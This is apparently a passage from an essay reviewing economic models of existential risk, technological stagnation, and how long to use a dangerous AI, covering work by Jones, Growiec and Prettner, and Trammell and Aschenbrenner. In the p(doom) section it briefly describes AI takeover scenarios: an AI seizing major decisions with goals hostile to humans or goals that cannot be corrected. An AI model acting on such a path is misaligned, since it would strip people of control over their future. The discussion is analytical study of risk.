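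All of this applies to a permanent halt. A society that stops temporarily faces the risk of the halt and later the risk of the crossing. A ten-year halt adds 0.01 to cumulative risk if the present hazard is 0.1 percent a year, and 0.0002 if it is 0.002 percent. The halt lowers total risk if people use it to reduce the risk of the crossing by more than that amount, so it has to achieve less when the present hazard is lower. With X at 0.43, the crossing would have to become more than 2.3 percent less risky in the first case, and more than about 0.05 percent less risky in the second.

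### Stopping at an unsustainable level

Assuming a constant hazard may understate the danger of stagnation. The philosopher William MacAskill argues in *What We Owe the Future* (2022) that a society can stop at a level of technology it cannot sustain. If innovation had ended in the 1920s, people would have kept burning coal and oil, without developing good alternatives, until they wrecked the climate or ran out of fuel. MacAskill compares humanity to someone climbing a cliff without a rope, who will tire and eventually fall if they stay where they are.

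His argument matters because a danger that grows even slowly eventually becomes large, however low it starts. Suppose the hazard of a halted society begins at 0.002 percent a year and grows by 1 percent a year, doubling about every seventy years. Its cumulative risk then reaches 0.43 after about 540 years, instead of the 21,500 it would take at a constant hazard. Such an increase could come from the spread of methods for making pathogens or the exhaustion of a resource that nobody had learned to replace.

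It is less clear how well the argument applies today. The 1920s had no practical replacement for fossil fuels, but a society that stopped now could keep building solar panels and nuclear reactors. It could also make much more use of existing protections. Ord describes air filtration, germicidal ultraviolet light and genetic sequencing that can detect an unknown virus in waste water, none of which is yet in general use. The hazard during a halt could therefore fall for a century or two, then rise or stay flat once society had put everything useful in place.

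### A halt that nobody chooses

Stagnation need not be a policy. The economist Charles Jones, in *The End of Economic Growth?* (2022), shows how it could follow from falling birth rates. In his model, people produce ideas, and ideas raise the level of technology. In the simplest version, the growth rate of technology is proportional to the population. If technology now grows at rate g, and the population shrinks at a constant rate n, then growth also shrinks at rate n. Adding up all future growth gives

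g + smaller and smaller amounts for ever = g / n,

so technology never rises above exp(g/n) times its present level. With g at 2 percent a year and n at 1 percent, the ceiling is about 7.4 times today's level. If new ideas also become harder to find as technology advances, the ceiling is lower. Let θ measure how quickly they become harder. The ceiling is then (1 + θg/n) to the power 1/θ, and with θ = 3 technology does not even double.

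Jones calls this outcome the "Empty Planet". Technology approaches a ceiling while the population shrinks towards zero. If the ceiling lies among the dangerous levels, the world never gets past them. The shrinking population is also a danger in itself. At 1 percent a year, eight billion people would fall to the tournament's threshold of 5,000 in about 1,430 years, long before a nuclear hazard of 0.002 percent a year would be likely to kill them. Birth rates would have to stay low for more than forty generations, and it's hard to believe that no group would start growing again in that time. But Jones also finds that a society that waits too long to encourage larger families may be unable to return to growth, even if it then chooses the best available policy.

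Jones acknowledges that automation might make research productive enough for growth to continue with fewer people, a possibility that has become more important since he wrote. In his equation, it doesn't matter whether a person or a machine has an idea. If AI research assistants kept total research effort constant while the population fell, technology would advance without limit, though more and more slowly if ideas kept getting harder to find. The AI-assisted research of 2025 and 2026 therefore makes an unplanned halt less likely than population figures alone suggested.

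AI that does research also brings the largest risk in Ord's table closer. The tournament's forecasters stopped updating on 31 October 2022, a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT, so their medians don't reflect the systems that followed. Their answers to the question about artificial general intelligence suggest that many of them would now give higher estimates of AI risk. The danger of stopping may have grown as well. Ord expects language models to help more people learn how to make dangerous pathogens unless developers remove that ability. Most such models did not exist in 2022, but a halt in 2026 would leave them in use.

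## Models in which stopping is safe

Some economic models imply that society should stop technological progress. In these models, all the danger comes from further progress, so a society that stops is safe at once. The case for stopping is that as people get richer, they gain less from further wealth and lose more by dying. It does not depend on concern for the distant future.

### Russian roulette with new ideas

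*Life and Growth* (Jones 2013, published in the *Journal of Political Economy* in 2016) compares research to Russian roulette. One generation lives in each period and decides whether to do research. Research usually produces an idea that raises consumption by a fraction g, but with a small probability π it causes a disaster that kills the generation. A generation that does no research keeps the consumption it inherited and faces no danger.

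Let u(c) be the utility of living with consumption c, a number for how good that life is, with death counted as zero. Research is worth the risk if

(1 − π) × u(c(1 + g)) > u(c).

For small g, the richer life has a utility of about u(c) + u′(c)gc, where u′(c) is the utility of one more unit of consumption. Substituting this and rearranging gives

g > [π / (1 − π)] × v(c), where v(c) = u(c) / [u′(c)c].

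Here v(c) is the value of a period of life divided by what a person consumes in that period. In later work, Jones puts it at about six for the United States, where a year of life is worth around $250,000 and average consumption is around $40,000. Since g and π are constant across generations, whether research ever stops depends on how v(c) changes as people get richer.

That in turn depends on gamma (γ), which measures how fast the value of extra consumption falls. If γ is 1, doubling a person's consumption halves the value to them of another dollar. If γ is 2, doubling it cuts that value to a quarter. Jones uses a standard formula with an added constant ū:

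u(c) = ū + c^(1−γ) / (1 − γ), which gives v(c) = ūc^(γ−1) + 1 / (1 − γ).

When γ is above 1, the second term of u(c) is negative and shrinks towards zero as consumption grows, so utility rises towards ū but never reaches it. The value of life relative to consumption, v(c), rises without limit because each extra dollar adds less and less utility. Eventually further growth no longer justifies the risk, and research stops.

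The table shows a hypothetical case in which each round of research raises consumption by 2 percent and has a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing a disaster. In every row, v(c) starts at six.

| γ | Consumption when research stops | Rounds of research | Chance of disaster on the way |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | Research never stops | No end | Certain eventually |
| 1 | About a million times today's | About 700 | 50% |
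| 2 | 2.9 times today's | 55 | 5% |
| 3 | 1.7 times today's | 29 | 3% |

In the 2013 model, a new generation is born after each disaster. The table instead treats the first disaster as the end of humanity, an interpretation discussed in Jones's 2010 draft of *Life and Growth*.

When γ is exactly 1, utility has no upper limit, but research still stops because v(c) keeps rising slowly with wealth. By then, though, the society has already run a 50 percent risk of destroying itself. When γ is 2, research stops after consumption has merely tripled. Once consumption passes about 143 times today's level, not even unlimited wealth from the next discovery would justify a 1 in 1,000 risk, because people already have more than 99.9 percent of the utility that any amount of wealth could give them. In the 2010 draft, Jones compares extra consumption to eating sushi for breakfast when you already have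 it for lunch, dinner and a midnight snack, and another day of life is worth more than that.

Jones acknowledges that the roulette model omits an important benefit of research, which is that it saves lives, arguably more than it takes. In his fuller model, scientists can work either on ideas that raise consumption or on ideas that reduce mortality. If the value of extra consumption falls fast enough, the best policy moves scientists towards saving lives. Consumption might then grow at 1 percent a year instead of 4, but it never stops growing, and technology as a whole keeps advancing. *Life and Growth* therefore supports redirecting research more than it supports ending it.

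### How long to run a dangerous AI

In *The A.I. Dilemma* (2023; published in *American Economic Review: Insights* in 2024), Jones asks how long a society should use an AI that speeds up growth but might kill everyone. The society uses the AI for T years, during which consumption grows at rate g and the hazard rate is δ, so the chance of surviving is e^(−δT). The society then stops using the AI, and the survivors keep the level of consumption they have reached forever, in complete safety. To simplify the mathematics, Jones assumes that all the growth and all the risk arrive at once.

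With consumption starting at c₀, expected welfare is proportional to

e^(−δT) × u(c₀e^(gT)).

Another year of use risks losing u(c) with probability δ, and raises utility by about g × u′(c)c if everyone survives. The society should stop when the two are equal, which happens when

v(c\*) = g / δ.

For γ above 1, solving for the best level of consumption and the best number of years gives

c\* = [(1/ū) × (g/δ + 1/(γ − 1))]^(1/(γ−1)) and T\* = (1/g) × ln(c\*/c₀).

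Population size and the rate at which society discounts the future both cancel out. A larger future makes extinction worse, but it also increases the number of people who enjoy the extra consumption by exactly the same proportion.

Jones assumes that the AI raises growth to 10 percent a year and that v(c) starts at six. He tries hazard rates of 1 and 2 percent a year, both of which he calls "completely made up". At 1 percent, he gets these results:

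| γ | Years of use | Rise in consumption | Chance of extinction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | 55-fold | 33% |
| 2 | 4.5 | 1.57-fold | 4% |
| 3 | 2.4 | 1.27-fold | 2% |

If γ is 2 and today's consumption counts as 1, v(c) equals 7c − 1. It reaches g/δ, which is 10, when consumption is 11/7 of today's level, which takes four and a half years at 10 percent annual growth. If γ is 1, v(c) rises only with the logarithm of consumption, so the same increase from 6 to 10 takes forty years.

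With growth of 10 percent, a society whose γ is 1 or more should use the AI only if the hazard rate is below about 1.67 percent a year. Below that rate, γ affects how long the society should use it. At a hazard rate of 2 percent, the society should never use it, because the ratio g/δ is 5, which is already less than the value of life today, and that value rises as the society gets richer. For γ at 1, doubling the hazard rate from 1 to 2 percent therefore reduces the recommended period of use from forty years to zero, and nobody can estimate the hazard of future AI to within a factor of two.

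Jones also points out that poorer people should be more willing to accept risk, because extra consumption is worth more to them. With γ at 2, someone who consumes half as much as the average American has a v(c) of only 2.5 and would accept a hazard rate of up to 4 percent a year. A halt that benefits the average American could therefore leave most of the world worse off.

### An AI that also lengthens lives

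In a second model, Jones asks what one-off chance of extinction would be worth accepting to adopt an AI permanently. Without the AI, consumption grows by 2 percent a year and each person has a 1 percent chance of dying each year. With it, either growth rises to 10 percent or consumption immediately becomes infinite, an extreme version of what economists call a singularity. The AI may also halve the death rate, which raises life expectancy from 100 years to 200.

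| γ | 10% growth | Infinite consumption | 10% growth, death rate halved | Infinite consumption, death rate halved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35% | 93% | 57% | 95% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 7.1% | 29% | 30% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 2.6% | 27% | 27% |

These are the largest risks worth accepting, according to the November 2023 working paper. Jones revised this second model in April 2024, as he notes on his page *Research Papers by Charles I. Jones*.

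With γ at 2, even infinite consumption justifies only a 7 percent risk, because it can't raise utility above ū. Halving the death rate justifies a much larger risk, because longer life is a benefit of the same kind as avoiding extinction. Jones discounts future years at 1 percent, and the chance of dying adds another 1 percent, so a constant stream of utility is worth 1/0.02, or 50, times its annual amount. Halving the death rate raises that multiple to 1/0.015, or about 67, so a person would accept up to a 25 percent chance of losing everything in exchange, even with no increase in consumption.

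Giving more weight to the future has opposite effects in the two cases. If the AI only makes people richer, the acceptable risk falls towards zero, because a longer future is at stake and wealth adds only a limited amount to it. If the AI also halves the death rate, the acceptable risk rises above 90 percent, even with γ at 3. That figure would be much lower if Jones had chosen a slightly higher discount rate. Discounting and mortality together come to 0.55 percent a year without the AI and only 0.05 percent with it, which makes the future eleven times as valuable. Jones also gives a simpler example without discounting, in which the same number of people are born each year but live twice as long. The population doubles, and somebody who wants to maximise total welfare would accept a 50 percent risk.

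These large numbers all depend on the assumption that the choice is between adopting a dangerous AI now and never having its medical benefits. Jones says it may be better to wait until the AI is safer. He also leaves out spending on safety, which he considers separately in *How much should we spend to reduce A.I.'s existential risk?* (Jones 2025). His welfare calculation treats a 10 percent chance of human extinction as no worse than the certain death of a tenth of the population, since each person has a 10 percent chance of dying in both cases. He accepts that many people would consider extinction worse and would accept less risk.

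### Extinction that comes later

Jones treats extinction as something that either happens when the AI arrives or never does. Growiec and Prettner (2026), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, also allow it to happen years later. "P(doom)" is an informal name for the probability that AI will drive humanity extinct or permanently take away its control over its future. They break it into four probabilities:

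- p₁: AI arrives that can do every economically valuable task better than humans.
- p₂: that AI takes over the world's main decisions.
- p₃: the goals of the AI that takes over conflict with human flourishing from the start.
- p₄: its goals are good at first, but nobody can correct them when they later turn out to be wrong.

Catastrophe can follow from bad goals or from good goals that go wrong, so

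p(doom) = p₁p₂p₃ + p₁p₂(1 − p₃)p₄.

If each of the four probabilities is 50 percent, p(doom) is about 19 percent. It is almost the same if the AI is certain to arrive, has a 30 percent chance of taking over, a 30 percent chance of starting with bad goals and a 50 percent chance of being impossible to correct. The economic prospects are better in the second case, because the AI is sure to arrive and humans will probably stay in control of it. Growiec and Prettner stress that these numbers are rough guesses.

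In their account, very fast growth requires an AI takeover, because slow human decisions would otherwise hold the economy back. After a takeover, output might grow at 20 to 30 percent a year, in line with past growth in computing power. Without a takeover, AI would bring more modest growth and pose no extinction risk. They doubt that humans would stay in control, since companies and armies that kept humans in charge would lose to rivals that didn't.

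In one of their scenarios, an AI fails to recognise or limit the side effects of the growth it creates, so extinction risk rises with consumption. Suppose the hazard rate starts at 0.01 percent a year and rises in proportion to consumption. Cumulative hazard then reaches 1 after about 31 years if consumption grows at 25 percent a year, and after about 265 years if it grows at 2 percent. The faster-growing society is more than ten times as rich when it reaches that point as the slower one is when it does, but with γ above 1, most of the extra wealth adds very little to utility. If growth stopped, this society would still not be safe, because the hazard would remain at whatever level it had reached. Humans could not order a halt after a takeover, so the choice that matters is whether to build the AI.

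Growiec and Prettner find that with γ above 1, a government acting for everyone's benefit would accept very little extinction risk in exchange for faster growth and would pay a great deal to reduce that risk. If it couldn't reduce the risk to zero, it might prefer not to build the AI. This is because utility has an upper limit when γ is above 1, which is also why Jones's answers are cautious. Without an upper limit, enormous wealth can outweigh the risk of extinction, but they find that the government would still pay a lot for safety.

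### Adding a danger that progress would remove

Trammell and Aschenbrenner's objection that this literature treats stagnation as perfectly safe applies to these models. In the 2010 draft of *Life and Growth*, a society that stops playing Russian roulette in time "goes on forever", as do the survivors in *The A.I. Dilemma*. Growiec and Prettner acknowledge leaving out dangers unrelated to AI.

Trammell and Aschenbrenner argue that if some existing technology is already dangerous, further development can make the world safer by bringing protective technology sooner or by making people rich enough to want more safety. In the December 2024 version of their paper, they describe Jones as studying how to trade off AI development against AI risk, "assuming the tradeoff exists".

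A small change to Jones's first model shows how much this matters. Suppose a society that has stopped using the AI still faces a background hazard s every year. If ρ is the discount rate, its future is worth u(c)/(ρ + s) instead of u(c)/ρ. Suppose also that using the AI shrinks the background hazard at a rate k. The society should now stop when

g/v(c) + k × s/(ρ + s) = δ.

The first term is the benefit of greater wealth, and the second is the benefit of a safer world afterwards. If s is zero, this is Jones's original rule.

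The table gives the best number of years to use the AI when γ is 2 and both g and k are 10 percent a year. The background hazards are Ord's estimate for nuclear war and climate change together and Stern's estimate of 0.1 percent, both discussed earlier.

| Background hazard, per year | AI hazard 1%, discount rate 1% | AI hazard 2%, discount rate 1% | AI hazard 1%, discount rate 0.1% | AI hazard 2%, discount rate 0.1% |
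|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (Jones) | 4.5 | 0 | 4.5 | 0 |
| 0.002% | 4.6 | 0 | 5.6 | 0 |
| 0.1% | 9.1 | 2.4 | 23.6 | 15.9 |

If the background hazard is 0.002 percent, Jones's advice hardly changes. If it is 0.1 percent, the society should use the AI for about twice as long at the higher discount rate, and should use even the more dangerous AI for a while. The effect is much larger for a society that discounts the future less, because it values a lasting reduction in danger more. The second term works like the halved death rate in Jones's other model, except that it lengthens a civilisation's life instead of a person's.

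With no discounting, the second term equals k however small the background hazard is. Since k is larger than δ in this example, the society should never stop using the AI, even though its chance of surviving the AI then shrinks towards zero. Never stopping comes out ahead only because the future gets longer faster than the chance of reaching it gets smaller, and many people would refuse that gamble. A society that wanted the best chance of surviving the next thousand years would stop much sooner.

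### What survives the objection

The objection does not affect the argument about wealth. With γ at 2, the first term of the new rule falls from 1.67 percent today to 0.5 percent once consumption has tripled, whatever the background hazard is. Becoming even richer is therefore a poor reason for an already rich society to risk extinction, and the case for continuing has to rest mainly on making people safer or helping them live longer.

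The objection is also weaker against stopping a single technology than against stopping all of them. In the example, only the AI can reduce the background hazard. If vaccine research and better safeguards on nuclear weapons could reduce it just as well, a society could give up the AI, continue the other work and get most of the benefit without the AI's risk. The objection is therefore stronger against the roulette model, in which the only options are research or no research, than against *The A.I. Dilemma*, which is about one technology. Jones's AI results still hold if AI would do little to reduce the other dangers.

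Progress might also increase the background hazard, for example if using the AI left behind new weapons or methods for making pathogens that stayed dangerous after the society stopped using it. The second term would then be negative. The best period of use falls from four and a half years to zero if the background hazard starts at 0.1 percent a year and grows at 10 percent a year while the AI is in use, with a discount rate of 1 percent and an AI hazard of 1 percent. Existing dangers can therefore strengthen or weaken the case for stopping, depending on whether further progress would add to or reduce them.

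## How the speed of discovery changes its risk

In Jones's models, the danger of new technology depends on how many advances a society makes, not on how quickly it makes them. Twenty dangerous advances carry the same total risk whether they take twenty years or two hundred. In real research, speed might matter. Ten teams working on a new virus in the same year might be more than ten times as dangerous as one team, because there are too few trained staff for all of them. They might be less than ten times as dangerous if the main threat is a power failure in a building they all share.

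### How the hazard rate rises with speed

In the December 2024 version of their paper, Trammell and Aschenbrenner let the hazard rate depend on speed. Leaving safety policy aside for now, their formula is

δ = δ̄ × A^α × speed^ζ.

A is again the level of technology, and speed is the rate at which A rises. The constant δ̄ sets the overall scale of the danger, α affects whether later advances are more dangerous than earlier ones, and ζ determines how steeply the hazard rate rises with speed. If ζ is 0, speed has no effect, and all the danger is state risk. If ζ is above 0, the hazard disappears when technology stops advancing, so all the danger is transition risk.

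Doubling the speed multiplies the hazard rate by 2^ζ, but it also halves the time the world takes to cross any given stretch of technology. The risk of crossing that stretch therefore changes by a factor of 2^ζ / 2, or 2^(ζ−1). Adding up risk by level of technology instead of by year gives the general form:

X = ∫ δ̄ × A^α × speed^(ζ−1) dA.

The table shows a hypothetical stretch of technology that adds 0.2 to cumulative risk at the usual speed.

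| Zeta | Half speed | Usual speed | Double speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| 0.5 | 0.28 | 0.20 | 0.14 |
| 1 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| 2 | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.40 |

Without policy, acceleration lowers cumulative risk if zeta is below 1, leaves it unchanged if zeta is 1, and raises it if zeta is above 1. Jones's models correspond to a zeta of 1.

These results apply to a limited stretch of technology, or to a future in which total risk is finite. If technology grows at a steady percentage rate, the hazard rate is proportional to A^(α+ζ). Trammell and Aschenbrenner point out that anyone who thinks the hazard rate has risen over a long period of steady growth must think α + ζ is positive, which means each 1 percent improvement is more dangerous than the last. If this pattern continued forever and nobody acted to reduce the danger, catastrophe would be certain at any steady rate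 of growth.

### Experiments run together and in turn

Suppose an experiment carries a 0.1 percent risk of catastrophe when it is the only one a laboratory runs that year. Running two in successive years carries a total risk of about 0.2 percent. Running both in the same year carries a total risk of 0.14 percent if zeta is 0.5, 0.2 percent if zeta is 1, and 0.4 percent if zeta is 2.

A zeta of 1 describes experiments whose risks are independent. A mistake in one laboratory doesn't make a mistake in another more likely, so the total risk is the same whether the two experiments are a day or a decade apart.

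Zeta is below 1 if experiments share a danger that depends mainly on time. For example, if a power failure would release every virus in a building, running two experiments in the same year rather than in separate years exposes the world to one year of possible failures instead of two.

Zeta is above 1 if experiments make each other more dangerous. Two outbreaks at once could overwhelm hospitals that would have coped with either one alone. A second team that doesn't wait for the first team's results might also miss a warning that would have made its own experiment safer. This is probably what most people mean when they say that society needs time to learn from each discovery.

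Nobody has measured zeta, and Trammell and Aschenbrenner say they chose the formula mainly for its simplicity. A single value is unlikely to hold at every speed. If zeta were always 0.5, the world could make its discoveries ten thousand times as fast and face a hundredth of the total risk. Zeta seems more likely to be close to 1 when research is slow and laboratories rarely affect each other, and to rise as research speeds up.

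Zeta also affects whether steady progress carries less transition risk than a pause followed by a rush. For example, research might stop for a year, then run at double speed for a year to catch up. With zeta at 2, the hazard in the second year is four times the usual rate, so the two years together carry twice the transition risk of two years at a steady pace. With zeta at 0.5, they carry about 30 percent less risk than at a steady pace.

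### Why stopping can be safest when slowing down is not

Even if all the danger comes from making advances, so that stopping completely is safest, slowing down isn't necessarily the next safest option. A person standing still in a minefield is safe, but a person who walks across it slowly has to step on the same ground as one who crosses quickly.

With zeta at 0.5, slowing progress to a hundredth of its usual speed multiplies the risk of advancing through a given range of technology by ten. Slowing further raises the risk more, but stopping completely reduces it to zero. Trammell and Aschenbrenner explain that a society that stops never reaches the later technologies. A society that slows down still reaches all of them, and its speed affects only how much risk it takes on at each level.

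The sudden drop to zero appears only over an unlimited period. In the same example, the slower society's yearly hazard is a tenth of the usual rate. If all advances are equally dangerous, it would face a tenth of the usual risk over the next century, while making only one year's worth of progress. It would face ten times the usual risk only if it continued for a hundred times as long.

Jones advises a rich enough society to stop, but Trammell and Aschenbrenner show in an appendix that this advice depends on zeta being exactly 1. An advance might carry a 1 in 1,000 risk at the usual speed, which is too much for its benefit. If zeta is 2, a society could make the same advance at a hundredth of the speed and face a risk of only 1 in 100,000, so it would do better to continue very slowly than to give up the advance forever.

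With zeta at 0.5, the society could reduce the risk to 1 in 10,000 by going a hundred times as fast. Small departures of zeta from 1 in either direction therefore remove the case for a permanent stop, although values above and below 1 support opposite policies on speed. This result concerns welfare, including the benefits of higher consumption. If only survival mattered and there were no state risk, stopping would still be safest.

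### The safest speed when both kinds of risk exist

If zeta is 1, going faster reduces state risk without affecting transition risk. This is the case in Gan's scenario for advanced AI, where, at full speed, half the hazard is state risk and half is transition risk. If safety research achieved nothing, doubling the speed throughout would lower the probability of catastrophe from 75 to about 65 percent, and halving it would raise the probability to about 88 percent. No speed could bring the probability below 50 percent, because the risk from training each stronger model would remain.

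If zeta is above 1, there is a safest speed, because going faster reduces state risk but increases transition risk. As an illustration, suppose the state risk is s per year at every level of technology, and technology grows at a rate v. For a fixed stretch of technology, cumulative risk is proportional to

s/v + c × v^(ζ−1),

where c sets the scale of the transition risk. With zeta at 2, this is s/v + cv, which is smallest when

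v = √(s/c).

The table gives the cumulative risk the world would face while technology rises to ten times its present level. It sets c at 0.25, so growth of 2 percent a year creates a transition hazard of 0.01 percent a year. The values of c and zeta are invented. The highest state risk is Stern's convention, and the lowest is Ord's estimate for nuclear war and climate change together.

| Growth of technology per year | State risk 0.1% a year | State risk 0.01% a year | State risk 0.002% a year |
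|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.236 | 0.029 | 0.010 |
| 2% | 0.127 | 0.023 | 0.014 |
| 4% | 0.081 | 0.029 | 0.024 |
| 8% | 0.075 | 0.049 | 0.047 |
| Safest speed | 6.3% | 2% | 0.9% |

If growth is now 2 percent, as in Trammell and Aschenbrenner's simulation, the world should roughly triple that rate in the first case, keep it the same in the second, and cut it by more than half in the third. The cases differ only in how dangerous present technology is.

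The safest speed also depends on c and zeta. If c were ten times as large, all three speeds would fall by about two-thirds, to 2, 0.6 and 0.3 percent. If zeta changes instead, and the transition hazard at 2 percent growth stays the same, the safest speed for a state risk of 0.1 percent is about 15 percent with zeta at 1.5 and about 3.4 percent with zeta at 3. But small errors in speed add little risk. With zeta at 2, growing at twice or half the safest rate raises cumulative risk by only 25 percent.

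The safest speed here corresponds to the risk-minimising growth rate in the December 2025 version of Trammell and Aschenbrenner's paper. They explain, as quoted in *Strategy*, a post on the business blog 2PM, that the safest growth rate may be finite if the hazard rate rises more than in proportion to the rate of experimentation, but "as long as there is any state risk at all, it remains positive".

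The table is consistent with this, since the safest growth rate is positive in every column. With a state risk of 0.002 percent, though, it is below 1 percent. A positive safest rate means that permanent stagnation isn't the safest course over an unlimited future, but it doesn't show that the world is growing too slowly. 2PM's claim that "slower progress only becomes safer under extremely narrow conditions" is too strong, because slower progress is safer whenever growth is above the safest rate, and nobody knows whether it is.

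### How much of the risk would have to be state risk

There is a way to compare the two kinds of risk without knowing c. Let f be the share of total risk on some stretch of technology that is state risk at the present speed. Going 1 percent faster reduces that part by about 1 percent and increases the rest by about (ζ − 1) percent. Total risk therefore falls if

ζ < 1 / (1 − f).

If half the risk is state risk, a small acceleration makes the world safer as long as zeta is below 2. If only a fifth is state risk, zeta must be below 1.25.

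In Ord's estimates for the next century, dangers that clearly already exist make up less than 2 percent of the total risk. If all the rest were transition risk, slowing down would be safer even if experiments had only a slight tendency to make each other more dangerous (any zeta above about 1.02). Counting his entire estimate for engineered pandemics as state risk raises the threshold to about 1.24.

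Much of the danger from future technology, including AI, may also be state risk. If half of the remaining risk in Ord's estimates were state risk, the threshold would be about 2. The case for a slowdown therefore depends heavily on how long new technologies stay dangerous, which Ord's estimates don't show.

### What changes when society responds to danger

So far, faster research has had no effect on safety precautions. Trammell and Aschenbrenner's full formula includes them:

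δ = δ̄ × A^α × speed^ζ × x^β.

Here x is the share of possible consumption that people keep. They give up the rest for safety, either by spending on protection or by doing without dangerous products. Beta (β) measures how strongly this sacrifice reduces the hazard rate. With beta at 2, giving up 1 percent of consumption lowers the hazard rate by about 2 percent.

When faster progress raises the hazard, a government that weighs consumption against survival gives up more consumption. Trammell and Aschenbrenner find that, for γ above 1, a brief acceleration then lowers cumulative risk if

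ζ < 1 + β / (γ − 1).

This condition applies once the government has begun to sacrifice consumption for safety. Under the best policy, the share x changes in proportion to speed^(−ζ/(β+γ−1)). After that response, the hazard rate rises only in proportion to speed^(ζ(γ−1)/(β+γ−1)). Acceleration lowers total risk if this exponent is below 1, because the hazard rate rises by a smaller factor than the time falls.

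The table shows what happens when the speed briefly doubles, with beta and zeta both at 2. Without a response, the risk of each advance would double.

| γ | Acceleration lowers risk if zeta is below | Extra cut in consumption | Change in the risk of each advance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 5 | 43% | −34% |
| 2 | 3 | 37% | −21% |
| 3 | 2 | 29% | None |
| 4 | 1.67 | 24% | +15% |

The response is weaker when γ is high, even though people with a high γ care less about extra wealth. Each further cut in consumption quickly becomes more painful for them, so the government stops at a smaller cut.

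The result requires a government to cut consumption by 43 percent when research doubles in speed, which is hard to imagine. If safety spending worked better, the necessary cut would be smaller, about 6.5 percent with β at 20 and γ at 1.5. In either case, the government would have to act as soon as the danger rose.

Trammell and Aschenbrenner note that γ is often taken to be 2 or less, and that their condition then holds in a wide range of cases. This is partly because they assume that β is greater than α + ζ, which limits their analysis to worlds where people can afford to make advanced technology safe. Otherwise, safety spending couldn't keep up with the danger unless consumption fell towards zero. If α is at least −1 and γ is at most 2, this assumption guarantees that ζ is below the threshold.

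The condition may also not apply yet. Until the government starts giving up consumption for safety, the threshold is still 1, provided the acceleration is too small to trigger that sacrifice. In Trammell and Aschenbrenner's simulation, safety efforts begin about 25 years from now. They acknowledge that such a sudden start is unrealistic, and in a variant of their state-risk model the effort grows gradually from the beginning. Real governments already spend something on safety, but they probably wouldn't respond to faster research as strongly as the table requires.

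### One safety effort for many experiments

The policy result also depends on the formula's assumption that giving up a certain share of consumption reduces the danger of every current experiment by the same proportion, however many there are. Trammell and Aschenbrenner give the example of monitoring waste water for new diseases, which can provide early warning of an outbreak from any of a hundred laboratories as easily as from one. The assumption does not fit safety equipment, because each laboratory needs its own.

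Suppose ten experiments each take a year, and either form of protection costs $10 million a year. Monitoring would cost $100 million if the experiments ran one after another, but $10 million if they all ran in the same year. The society could spend the savings on better monitoring, which would make the faster programme safer.

If each laboratory needs $10 million of its own equipment, the total cost is $100 million at either speed. Under the faster programme, the society has to pay it all in one year. Giving up so much consumption at once is more painful, so the society may buy slightly less protection for each experiment. Acceleration could then raise cumulative risk even if zeta is 1. Trammell and Aschenbrenner accept that their formula overstates the advantage of running experiments together, and describe their model as "in no sense a thorough study" of growth and transition risk.

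Even protection that covers every experiment may take time to build. In Gan's model, safety knowledge reduces the danger of all later AI systems by the same proportion, so many projects can share it, but a laboratory has to accumulate it through research. At the productivity Gan uses in his main scenario, a laboratory would need 2.9 months to halve the hazard even if it devoted all its computing power to safety. If AI development suddenly doubled in speed, the laboratory couldn't immediately double its safety knowledge.

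## How wealth can lead a society to buy safety

If speed is the only thing that helps, people who think technology has made the world more dangerous have to hope that later technology happens to be safer. Trammell and Aschenbrenner's main model does not assume that it will be. In the model, every advance raises the hazard rate but also makes people richer, and richer people are willing to give up more for safety. If they give up enough, the hazard rate rises for a while and then falls.

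This is the existential risk Kuznets curve, named after the economist Simon Kuznets, who suggested in the 1950s that inequality first grows and then shrinks as a country develops. Aschenbrenner found such a curve in an earlier model, in which society also directs its research towards safety.

### The choice between consumption and safety

All the danger in the model is state risk. The level of technology, A, is the most that people could consume if they gave up nothing for safety, and it grows at a constant rate g. A planner, who stands for a government acting on everyone's behalf, chooses the share x of that possible consumption that people keep. Actual consumption is then

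C = A × x.

As before, people give up the remaining share, 1 − x, for safety. The hazard rate is

δ = δ̄ × A^α × x^β,

which is the formula used above for transition risk, without the term for speed.

If x stays the same, a 1 percent advance in technology raises the hazard rate by α percent. Trammell and Aschenbrenner assume that α is positive, so technology never makes the world safer by itself. They do this to concede as much as possible to people who think technology has raised the risk so far. Any fall in the hazard rate in the 2024 model therefore comes from wealth, whereas their December 2025 abstract also counts protective technology.

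Giving up 1 percent of consumption lowers the hazard rate by β percent. They assume that β is above 1, so the first sacrifices achieve more than later ones of the same size.

They also need β to be greater than α. To see why, suppose technology doubles while people go on consuming exactly what they did before, so x halves. With α at 1 and β at 2, the new technology doubles the hazard and the extra safety effort divides it by four, leaving half the original hazard. With α at 3 and β at 2, the new technology multiplies the hazard by eight, and the same effort leaves it twice as high as before. Substituting x = C/A gives the general rule:

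δ = δ̄ × A^(α−β) × C^β.

If consumption stays constant, the hazard rate falls as technology advances only if β exceeds α. Otherwise, people could keep the hazard rate falling only by consuming less and less. Trammell and Aschenbrenner regard a future in which consumption shrinks to nothing as another form of civilisational destruction.

This is a strong assumption. It means that a society can always make itself safer by spending only its new wealth, however advanced its technology becomes. Nobody knows whether that will be true of engineered pathogens or very capable AI.

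### When a sacrifice becomes worth making

The planner maximises expected utility over all future time, discounting later years at a rate ρ. Let v be the value of the future, which is the sum of all utility still to come, with each year's utility discounted and weighted by the chance that civilisation survives to that year. A catastrophe would destroy v.

Giving up 1 percent of consumption for a year costs 1 percent of C × u′(C), where u′(C) is the utility of one more unit of consumption. It also lowers the hazard rate by β percent, which is worth β percent of δ × v. While the cost is larger than the benefit, the planner gives up nothing. After that, the planner gives up just enough to keep the two equal:

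C × u′(C) = β × δ × v.

The utility function is u(C) = (C^(1−γ) − 1) / (1 − γ), so the left-hand side is simply C^(1−γ).

In Trammell and Aschenbrenner's simulation, technology grows at 2 percent a year, the discount rate is also 2 percent, γ is 1.5, α is 1 and β is 2. The present hazard rate is about 0.11 percent a year, close to Stern's figure. With these values, the planner gives up no consumption for safety today because the benefit would be too small. The future is worth about 210 times what people now consume in a year. Giving up 1 percent of a year's consumption would lower the hazard rate by 2 percent of its present level, or about 0.002 percentage points. Multiplying that reduction by the value of the future gives a benefit of only 0.45 percent of a year's consumption, less than half of what people would give up.

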